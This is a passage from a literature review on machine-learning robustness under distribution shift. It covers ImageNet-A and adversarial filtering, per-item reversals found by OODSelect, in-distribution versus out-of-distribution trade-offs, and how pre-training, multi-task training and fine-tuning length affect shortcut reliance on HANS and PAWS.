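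Fine-tuning itself seems to cause part of this difference. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell. Similarly, Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models classifying CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 formed a separate line, with a smaller drop between the original test set and the re-collected one. A common explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model shortcuts, which would inflate its benchmark score relative to a zero-shot model's.

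These surveys are good evidence about natural shifts, but they do not settle what happens on adversarially constructed test sets. Awadalla and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial shifts. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation can become highly non-linear if someone who knows the tested models picks the shift. Taori and colleagues found that, among models outside the standard group, effective robustness to small adversarial pixel changes had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a natural shift.

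### Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, an adversarial counterpart to ImageNet with 7,500 ordinary photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes. They chose classes for which a mistake would be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, and avoided distinctions as fine as the one between Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

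Hendrycks and colleagues used two ResNet-50 networks as the adversary. ResNet-50 is a widely used design that scores about 76% on ImageNet. They downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had labelled them. They removed a photograph if the networks classified any of ten crops of it correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To vary the mistakes, they then limited how often any one confusion could occur. Finally, they picked clear photographs of a single kind of object by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they selected 80 of those.

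The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, so a model can score low on ImageNet-A, as on ANLI, and still do well on most of the original material.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Ordinary classifiers also get about 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, however, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% and AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, scored 1.8%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

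Backgrounds are one reason ImageNet-A is difficult. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that its objects are often small, or in cluttered or unusual settings, such as a stingray on a shore. When they cropped each photograph to the object, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 0% to 25%. About 17 points of that came from removing the background, and the rest from enlarging the object. Bad labels explain much less of the difficulty. Li and colleagues discarded only 127 photographs, under 2% of the total, because they showed several kinds of object or nothing recognizable as the labelled one.

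### Pre-training and ImageNet-A

Early experiments with pre-training gave mixed results. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 11.4%, compared with 2.2% without pre-training. Pre-training on Places365, a collection of scene images, gave 1.6%. The architecture was the same each time, so the content of the pre-training data mattered.

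Pre-training on a much larger scale had a much larger effect. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared a network trained on ImageNet alone with four networks that Facebook had pre-trained on about a billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The accuracies are in percent:

| ResNeXt-101 version | Pre-training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
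| 32x8d | None | 79.3 | 10.2 |
| 32x8d | Instagram | 82.2 | 45.4 |
| 32x16d | Instagram | 84.2 | 53.1 |
| 32x32d | Instagram | 85.1 | 58.1 |
| 32x48d | Instagram | 85.4 | 61.0 |

The contrast between 10.2% and 61.0% overstates the effect of pre-training, because the last network is also much larger than the first. The networks in the top two rows have the same architecture, and pre-training added 2.9 points on ImageNet and 35.2 on ImageNet-A, or about 12 ImageNet-A points per ImageNet point. Making the pre-trained network larger then added 3.2 points on ImageNet and 15.6 on ImageNet-A, or about 5 per ImageNet point. All five networks ranked in the same order on both test sets, but the same ImageNet gain came with more than twice as large an ImageNet-A gain when it resulted from pre-training rather than from a larger network.

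A comparison with EfficientNet-B7 also supports this reading. Trained on ImageNet alone, that model scores 84.4% on ImageNet, and Li and colleagues measured 38.1% on ImageNet-A. The second-smallest Instagram network scores 84.2% on ImageNet but 15 points higher than EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet-A. The two models also differ in architecture, so pre-training may not explain the whole gap.

### Why the line bends

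Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, tested 962 models on ImageNet and ImageNet-A. Many models that scored below 80% on ImageNet scored almost zero on ImageNet-A, and 801 of the 962 scored under 30% on ImageNet-A. Above 80% on ImageNet, ImageNet-A scores rose rapidly. Peychev and colleagues think the number of parameters was the main driver of the rise.

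Taori and colleagues had found the same bend in their smaller collection, at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the adversary model. Models below that level scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above it, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. They measured ImageNet accuracy on the 200 shared classes only, so this slope is not directly comparable with those calculated from Orhan's results.

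The bend follows from how the filter works. Suppose photographs have a fixed order of difficulty, and each model solves all of them up to some point and none beyond it. If the adversary model solves the easiest 76%, the filter removes those and leaves the hardest 24%. A model that solves 82% of the original photographs then solves a quarter of the filtered test set (6 of the remaining 24 percentage points).

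| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% |
| 76% (adversary model) | 0% |
| 82% | 25% |
| 88% | 50% |
| 94% | 75% |

A line fitted to the three weakest models would predict 0% accuracy on the filtered set for every stronger model, but each benchmark point above 76% actually corresponds to about four more points on the filtered set.

Real models solve photographs in roughly the same order, which is close enough for the example to be useful. Peychev and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a more accurate model's errors are typically a subset of a less accurate model's. A model weaker than the adversary will therefore fail on nearly everything the adversary failed on. This would explain why AlexNet and the retrained ResNet-50 scored within half a point of each other on ImageNet-A, although ResNet-50 is far better on ImageNet.

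The bend also affects effective robustness. If the baseline were fitted only to models below the bend, almost any strong model would seem remarkably robust, even without any special property. Taori and colleagues avoided this by fitting separate lines to models below and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

The first models tested on ImageNet-A lost a very large amount of accuracy, but stronger models recovered it quickly. On natural shifts, the first models lose less accuracy, but later models close the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder shift. As a parallel from language, they cite Swag, the adversarially filtered predecessor of HellaSwag. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

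### Scores in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-A has since become an easy test for the best models. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 92.6% for their largest model, slightly above the estimate for people. They pre-trained it to match 5.4 billion web images with the accompanying text, then trained it briefly on captioned videos. It classifies photographs zero-shot, by comparing them with descriptions of the classes, and scores 85.4% on ImageNet. Its ImageNet-A score is probably higher because that test has only 200 classes, chosen to be easy to tell apart.

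Some of the success may come from models having seen similar images in training. Li and colleagues warned that training images collected from the internet may come from the same sources as the photographs in ImageNet-A, which came from public websites.

Bolya and colleagues compared their models with others of the same general kind, all tested zero-shot. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

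| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, base | 78.2 | 55.0 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 78.4 | 62.4 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| Perception Encoder, large | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| DFN-H+ | 84.3 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| BASIC | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| CoCa | 86.3 | 90.2 |

Within the SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder families, larger models did better on both ImageNet and ImageNet-A. Across families, ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how strong models rank on ImageNet-A. DFN-H+ beats the large Perception Encoder by 0.8 points on ImageNet but trails it by 9.4 on ImageNet-A. Among the thirteen models in the full comparison that score at least 82% on ImageNet, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.68, partly because their ImageNet scores are all within about four points of one another. Surveys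 that range from very weak to very strong models produce higher correlations, but they are less useful for choosing between two good models.

More recent tests show the same spread. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) retested several models of similar size under one procedure. Three of them scored between 83.3% and 83.8% on ImageNet, but their scores on ImageNet-A were 82.0%, 85.6% and 90.2%.

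ImageNet accuracy predicts the level of ImageNet-A accuracy even less well when models have been trained in different ways. The base version of Perception Encoder, tested zero-shot, scores 78.4% on ImageNet and 62.4% on ImageNet-A, while Orhan's network without pre-training scored 79.3% and 10.2%. As in question answering, the zero-shot model did far better on the shifted data than would be expected of a model trained on the benchmark's own examples with the same benchmark score.

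Changes to the pre-training method can also improve accuracy on harder test sets more than on the standard benchmark. While developing Perception Encoder, Bolya and colleagues kept the pre-training images and the amount of computation fixed and changed other parts of the training one at a time. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over six test sets, including ImageNet itself and ImageNet-A. Ending the training with higher-resolution images raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average by 1.4. A new way of encoding positions within the image raised them by 0.3 and 0.9. In the largest model, the final training on videos added only 0.2 points on ImageNet but 1.4 on ImageNet-A, where it removed about a sixth of the remaining errors.

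## Re-analyses that look beneath the average

In the surveys, accuracy on a shifted test set is an average over hundreds or thousands of items. This average can rise with benchmark accuracy even if better models do worse on some items. Several research groups have therefore re-analyzed this kind of data, either to find such items or to check whether the choice of models had hidden a trade-off.

### Accuracy on single images

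In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) measured, for each image, how often models of a given overall accuracy classify it correctly. Some images followed the overall trend and some were easy or hard for every model, but on others accuracy fell as models improved. For example, one photograph labeled "Dalmatian" also shows a soccer ball. Only the more accurate models recognize the ball, which makes them less likely to answer "Dalmatian". The label is ambiguous in that case, but Kaplun and colleagues report that bad labels explain only some of the declines.

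They also put together CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of 1,000 images on which the usual trend is reversed. When standard models improved by 20% on the CIFAR-10 test set, their accuracy on these images fell by nearly 20%.

Pre-trained models had far fewer reversals, where accuracy on an image falls as training goes on, than randomly initialized models did, even when the two had the same architecture and overall accuracy. Their benchmark gains during fine-tuning were therefore offset by fewer losses on individual images.

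### How OODSelect works

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for much larger groups of items that reverse the trend. Their method, OODSelect, needs many models trained on the same data. They trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, with different architectures, settings and starting weights, some random and some pre-trained. They recorded each model's in-distribution accuracy and, for every item in the shifted test set, a 1 if the model got it right and a 0 if it did not. An invented example with four models and six images shows what the method looks for:

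| Model | Benchmark | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | All six | Images 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

Accuracy on all six images rises with the benchmark score, but accuracy on images 5 and 6 falls.

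With 70,000 images, nobody can check every possible subset. Adding one image at a time is not a reliable alternative, because an image's effect on the correlation depends on which others are already in the subset. OODSelect instead gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together, in small steps that reduce this quantity:

correlation(benchmark accuracy, weighted accuracy on the shifted images) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

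S is the desired number of images, and λ sets the size of the penalty for weights that do not add up to S. The weights end up close to 0 or 1, and the images with weights near 1 form the subset. Both accuracies are on the probit scale.

Salaudeen and colleagues use only 60% of the models for this search. They use another 20% to choose among versions of the result and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report.

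### What it found

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. For each dataset, these are the results for the largest subset that meets this threshold:

| Shifted test set | Items | Correlation, all items | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
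| Camelyon17 (tissue samples), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

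In the chest X-ray task, a model decides whether an image shows any abnormality. The training images come from four collections and the shifted ones from a fifth. Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 in their main text, but 0.85 and −0.46 in their full list of results. The correlation reverses in either case, and it reaches −0.83 on a subset of 50,000 and −0.99 on one of 30,000. For the wildlife photographs, a smaller subset of 1,000 has a correlation of −0.77.

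The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using it does not change their conclusions. Their conclusions do hold for the X-rays and the online comments, but in the subsets for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive, so models with higher benchmark scores still tended to do better. The PACS subset is also tiny, and its result is best read as showing almost no reversal.

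The size of a subset also overstates the number of images on which better models do worse. The search selects only for low correlation, so it can fill a subset with images that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. Suppose every model gets the same 80 of 100 images right, and accuracy on the other 20 falls steadily from 60% for the weakest model to 40% for the strongest. Accuracy on the whole subset then falls only from 92% to 88%, but the correlation is close to −1. So a reversal on 77% of the X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on each of them.

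### Can selection manufacture a reversal?

One objection is that a search through thousands of images will find a negative correlation whether or not it means anything. If models made some of their errors at random, weaker models would do better on a few images by chance, and a subset made up of those images would show a negative correlation.

The held-out models are good evidence against this objection, because a chance pattern in one group of models would not recur in another. Salaudeen and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which no architecture family, such as ResNets, appeared in both the search and the final test. The reversal on the chest X-rays weakened but did not disappear. The X-rays are their strongest case, so the smaller reversals might disappear under the stricter test.

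Salaudeen and colleagues also compared their subsets with random ones and with the images that models most often misclassify. Random subsets kept the positive trend, with a correlation of 0.84 on 55,000 random X-rays. The most-misclassified subsets usually had correlations near zero. From this they conclude that OODSelect does not simply pick images that are hard or mislabeled.

This second comparison is weaker than it looks. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays the correlation is exactly 0.00, presumably because hardly any model gets any of them right, so there are no differences in accuracy to correlate. In larger subsets, the hardest images sometimes reverse the trend. Among the 2,500 hardest images from hospital 5, the rank correlation is −0.74, compared with +0.26 in OODSelect's subset of the same size.

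The comparison also does not rule out wrong labels. If an X-ray shows a disease but is labeled as not showing it, a better model is more likely to detect the disease and be marked wrong. This would produce a reversal in held-out models too. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used the same pattern to look for faulty questions in nine language-model benchmarks. They flagged questions on which models' results did not fit their overall scores, including those that better models tended to get wrong, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. A question can also show this pattern because it tests a different skill, so not every such question is faulty.

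One of Salaudeen and colleagues' results suggests that wrong labels are not the whole explanation. They tested vision-language models zero-shot and found positive correlations on the selected subsets: 0.94 on the X-rays, 0.84 on the wildlife photographs and 0.62 on VLCS. If wrong labels had caused the reversals, better zero-shot models should have lost points on these subsets too, provided that they were accurate enough for the wrong labels to count against them. A shortcut in the benchmark's training data would affect only the models trained on it. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking the result as proof of robustness, because either both test sets are unfamiliar to the zero-shot models or both were in their pre-training data.

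Finally, they reply that the subsets have recognizable content. The selected wildlife photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones include centered bobcats in daylight, as in the training data. Among the X-rays, one category of disease around the lungs is more common in the subset than in the full set (68% against 61%), and the two sets also differ by sex, race and the presence of medical devices. The share of healthy X-rays is almost the same (39% against 38%), so the reversal does not come from an excess of one label.

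These differences show that the subsets are not arbitrary, but they don't identify a shortcut. A half-hidden bobcat at night is harder for every model, which explains low accuracy but not why better models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe the selected images, but the descriptions were unreliable. One description for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic".

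The replies rule out chance as the explanation in the strongest cases, but leave open how much is due to shortcuts and how much to labels. Having experts relabel a sample of the selected X-rays would help separate the two. The study also mixes pre-trained models with models trained from scratch, so it does not show whether the gain from pre-training reverses on these subsets.

### Trade-offs within one network

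*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) kept all the test items and changed which models were compared. Its main experiment used Camelyon17, the tissue samples on which Miller and colleagues had found no linear relationship. The dataset's creators had trained ten copies of one network from different random starts. Teney and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each copy, for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 models.

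Within nearly every copy, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. Most of the variation came from the number of passes, and the models' in-distribution accuracies differed little. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained 24 versions of the final layer at once, with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Among these models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

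The ten copies also differed in their overall accuracy at the new hospital, which can hide the trade-off. When Teney and colleagues plotted all the copies together and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band, with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. Researchers who train every model for the same length of time would see only this band. Salaudeen and colleagues compared 944 very different models on the same dataset and found strong positive correlations. The relationship on Camelyon17 can therefore look positive, absent or negative, depending on which models are compared.

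Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five further datasets. The trade-off was clear when a small BERT model sorted abstracts of scientific papers from a later period than its training data, and when models classified birds whose usual backgrounds had been swapped. On yearbook portraits from different periods, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models. On CivilComments, the trade-off was stronger when they fine-tuned the whole network than when they trained only its final layer.

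The benchmark gains in these experiments came from changes to the training on the task itself, not from more pre-training. The experiments give a reason not to choose the length of fine-tuning by benchmark score alone, but they provide little evidence about whether a gain from pre-training carries over. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate how common inverse patterns are, but they expect them mainly under large shifts, where more of the features that help in training become misleading. In earlier published results, they found a clear inverse pattern on three natural language inference benchmarks with severe shifts, and a positive one in question answering, where the shifts were milder.

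### Do shifted test sets reveal known shortcuts?

A good score on a shifted test set is evidence against reliance on shortcuts only if the shortcuts fail there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this for ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD. They used five shortcuts known from earlier work, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the passage when the question begins with "who". For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, and measured each model's relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

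They then ranked the models by their average drop and compared this ranking with the ranking on each test set. They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Test set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 |
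| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

A τ of 0.70 means that the two rankings agree on about 85% of pairs of models, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, barely better than chance. With only ten models, the differences among the top four rows mean little, but the gap between those rows and the bottom two is large. SQuAD is in the top four, so the ordinary benchmark score was a better guide to shortcut reliance than two of the five shifted sets. SQuAD had an advantage, though, because Štefánik and colleagues measured the shortcuts on its own questions.

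The models they trained themselves also give some evidence about pre-training. BERT-base scored 81.0% on SQuAD, with an average drop of 7.2% where a shortcut did not work. RoBERTa-base, with more pre-training text, scored 84.8% with a drop of 5.1%, and RoBERTa-large scored 87.9% with a drop of 3.9%. On AdversarialQA, the three models scored 20.7%, 25.8% and 33.8%. The models that scored higher on SQuAD relied less on these shortcuts and were more accurate on AdversarialQA, although all three still failed on most of it.

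A shifted test set can fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut because the set contains the same shortcut, and relying on it can even raise the score. RoBERTa-large's average drop was 16.2% when Štefánik and colleagues trained it on SearchQA, about five times the drop after training on SQuAD. But shared shortcuts cannot be the full explanation, because training on TriviaQA led to a drop of 15.3%, and TriviaQA had the best agreement as a test set. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are also responsible, since a model's score on them may depend heavily on how well it handles the format.

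### Does robustness on one test set carry over to another?

Results on a test set that exposes a shortcut may be a poor guide to a model's other weaknesses. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues examined this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), using two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and tested it repeatedly during training on seven other datasets, including HANS, ANLI and PAWS. They removed all items labelled neutral, so chance accuracy is 50%.

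Accuracies on two shifted test sets can rise together just because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues calculated a form of effective robustness for each test set, fitting the trend to stages of a model's fine-tuning instead of to many different models. They then correlated these values between test sets.

The correlation between effective robustness on two test sets followed no consistent pattern. It could be positive in one model and negative in another, and it did not become stronger in larger models. Part of this inconsistency may be noise, because OPT stayed close to chance on ANLI and PAWS, which leaves little real variation to correlate.

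The accuracies themselves show the problem more directly. These are averages over three runs on 128 MNLI examples, in percent:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 81.6 | 51.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 89.0 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 87.4 | 61.5 | 68.3 | 66.9 |

The larger OPT model gained about as much on HANS as on MNLI, but only two or three points on ANLI and PAWS. OLMo2 scored slightly lower than the larger OPT model on MNLI, but 15 points higher on ANLI and 18 points higher on PAWS. On HANS, the two were about two points apart, well within the variation between runs, so testing on HANS alone would not have revealed these gaps. The two families differ in more than their pre-training, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test sets during pre-training.

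## Controlled experiments on training data, pre-training and repeated runs

Published models usually differ in several ways at once, so researchers have also run controlled experiments that change one thing at a time and measure accuracy on both standard and adversarial test sets. They have varied the fine-tuning data, the amount of pre-training, the length of fine-tuning and the random seed, which sets random choices in training such as the order of the examples.

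### Removing counterexamples

Tu and colleagues asked why pre-training helped on HANS but not on PAWS. Pre-training may have taught the models enough English to reject the word-overlap shortcut without help from the fine-tuning data, or they may still have needed counterexamples in that data, but fewer than other models did. Such counterexamples are rare in the training data of both MNLI and QQP. MNLI has 727 with full word overlap, about one training pair in 540, and QQP has 247 pairs of questions that use the same words but are not paraphrases, about one in 1,500.

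To find out, they ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They removed the pairs with the most overlap and fine-tuned the models on the rest. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models after removing the same number of pairs at random. Once the high-overlap pairs removed made up 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pre-training. Random removal had no such effect. RoBERTa-large, which had the largest size and the most pre-training text, did slightly better than the others.

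This is strong evidence for the second explanation. Pre-training helped the models learn from the evidence against the shortcut in the fine-tuning data, and most of the benefit on HANS disappeared when that evidence was removed. But the removed 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, most of which overlapped only partly, so the experiment does not show that the 727 complete counterexamples would be enough on their own.

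The kinds of counterexample also matter. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict only the broadest version of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. Few contradict the subsequence or constituent versions. That fits the HANS results, where both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base did best on the word-overlap items.

### Why PAWS needs more examples

QQP has fewer counterexamples than MNLI, and its counterexamples also seem harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on up to 11,990 examples from either PAWS or HANS and tested them on held-out examples from the same set. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and the models had difficulty reaching about 90% even with all the examples.

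PAWS sentences are longer and grammatically more complex than HANS sentences. Parse trees, which diagram a sentence's grammar and tend to be taller for more complex sentences, average 11.4 levels in PAWS and 7.5 in HANS. Within PAWS, both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base did worse on longer sentences and on those with taller trees.

The learning curves probably make HANS look easier than it is, because its training and test items come from the same 30 templates and a model can score 100% by learning them. The counterexamples in MNLI are ordinary sentences, so a model has to generalise from them to the templates. Still, the curves make it plausible that 247 counterexamples are too few for PAWS, and that this is why BERT's gain on QQP did not carry over.

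### Training on several tasks at once

If the models lack counterexamples, an obvious remedy is to add some, but that requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Tu and colleagues instead tried multi-task learning, in which one model trains on several datasets together. The datasets share all of the network except the final layer. When MNLI was the main task, they added SNLI, QQP and PAWS. When QQP was the main task, they added MNLI, SNLI and HANS. The accuracies are in percent:

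| Model and training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, one task | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-base, several tasks | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, one task | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, several tasks | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 |

On paraphrase detection, the extra data added half a point or less to the benchmark score but more than nine points to the PAWS score. For BERT-base on natural language inference, it lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.8 points and raised HANS accuracy by 5.7, so choosing the version with the higher MNLI score would have meant choosing the one that did worse on HANS. RoBERTa-base did not gain on HANS, possibly because it could already learn what it needed from MNLI's counterexamples.

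The adversarial datasets among the extra data were not the main reason for the improvement. Leaving HANS out of the mixture lowered the PAWS score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Tu and colleagues then removed counterexamples from the mixture and fine-tuned BERT-base again:

| Removed from the training data | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 91.3 | 44.3 |
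| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 91.3 | 38.2 |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 91.4 | 45.0 |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 91.3 | 44.3 |

Removing 228 of QQP's 364,000 training pairs eliminated most of the gain on PAWS and left the QQP score unchanged. The other datasets had apparently helped BERT learn from the counterexamples in QQP. Two models with identical QQP scores differed by almost eight points on PAWS, so a benchmark score can reveal little about the training data.

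The best PAWS score in these experiments was 51.7%, about what random guessing would give. The remedy reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut, but they still did not do the task well.

### More pre-training, larger models and prompts

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, varied the pre-training. They used 14 models and 23 pairs of training and shifted test sets, covering natural language inference, sentiment analysis and question answering. Most of the shifts were natural, though the test sets included HANS.

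They fine-tuned each model on samples of different sizes and plotted its accuracy on the shifted test set against its benchmark accuracy. A higher curve means higher effective robustness. They also compared sample efficiency, or how few labelled examples a model needs to reach a given benchmark score. For example, BERT-large reached 79% on MNLI with 10,000 examples, while BERT-base needed 50,000. At that MNLI accuracy, the two models were about equally accurate on SNLI.

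The more sample-efficient model had higher effective robustness in 28 of 75 comparisons, about the same in 32, and lower in 15. Liu and colleagues see no consistent relationship between sample efficiency and effective robustness. The 32 ties are still encouraging for predicting shifted accuracy, because two models with the same effective robustness lie on one curve, so the difference between their benchmark scores predicts the difference between their shifted scores. The benchmark gain understates the improvement in shifted accuracy in the 28 cases and overstates it in the 15.

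The outcome depended on the task and even on the direction of the shift. These are the main effects on effective robustness:

| Change | Natural language inference | Sentiment analysis | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT model | Higher from SNLI to MNLI, unchanged from MNLI to SNLI | Higher from long film reviews to single sentences, lower from single sentences to long reviews | Mostly unchanged |
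| More pre-training text | Slightly higher in many cases | Higher for models fine-tuned on long reviews, unchanged from single sentences to long reviews | Little or no change |

The second row compares RoBERTa models pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words and word fragments. In sentiment analysis, effective robustness changed little between 10 million and 100 million, and changed more between 100 million and 1 billion. In one question-answering test, the models pre-trained on the least text had the highest effective robustness, though not necessarily the highest accuracy.

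A difference in text length explains the worst case in the table. Models fine-tuned on single sentences from film reviews, averaging about 20 words and word fragments, had to classify whole reviews averaging about 270. BERT-large did better than BERT-base on the sentences but almost exactly as well on the reviews, so its benchmark gain did not carry over to the longer texts.

Liu and colleagues also compared BERT with versions pre-trained on scientific papers or legal texts. All had the same architecture and number of pre-training steps. BERT needed fewer examples than the scientific version to reach a given score on MNLI, but the scientific version had higher effective robustness on inferences from medical records. The kind of pre-training text can thus change the relation between scores on the benchmark and the shifted test, even when the amount of pre-training stays the same. Pre-training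 mainly helps on tests whose text resembles the pre-training text.

Liu and colleagues studied HANS more closely in experiments on prompting, which rephrases a task as text for the model to complete so that it can use what it learned in pre-training more directly. BERT-base needed 192 SNLI examples to reach about 68% accuracy on SNLI with prompts, compared with 500 with ordinary fine-tuning. Both versions were close to chance on HANS. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompting only helped the model learn the shortcut from fewer examples.

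The removal experiments suggest another reason for the failure. If counterexamples are about as rare in SNLI as in MNLI, a sample of 500 pairs would contain about one, which gives a model almost nothing to learn from. Without any SNLI training, the prompted model scored only slightly above chance on SNLI. Training on a few hundred examples raised that score but greatly lowered its score on HANS.

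### How long to fine-tune

Fine-tuning for longer can raise adversarial accuracy even after the benchmark score stops rising. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 passes over the training data, its accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth.

The counterexamples again explain why accuracy on HANS keeps rising after the benchmark score levels off. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) finds that most MNLI examples are easy to learn, so a few passes through the training data are enough for a high score. Tu and colleagues tracked the harder minority, the non-entailment pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. BERT-base took more than 15 passes to fit these training pairs almost perfectly. Its accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind levelled off around the tenth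 pass, compared with the fifth for all held-out pairs. A developer who stops training when the benchmark score stops improving will therefore miss some of the gain on HANS.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned image models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. They tested the CIFAR-10 models on a re-collected version of that benchmark, and the ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and a set of artworks and other renderings of ImageNet's objects. Models trained from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any point. In pre-trained models, it rose until partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and the renderings.

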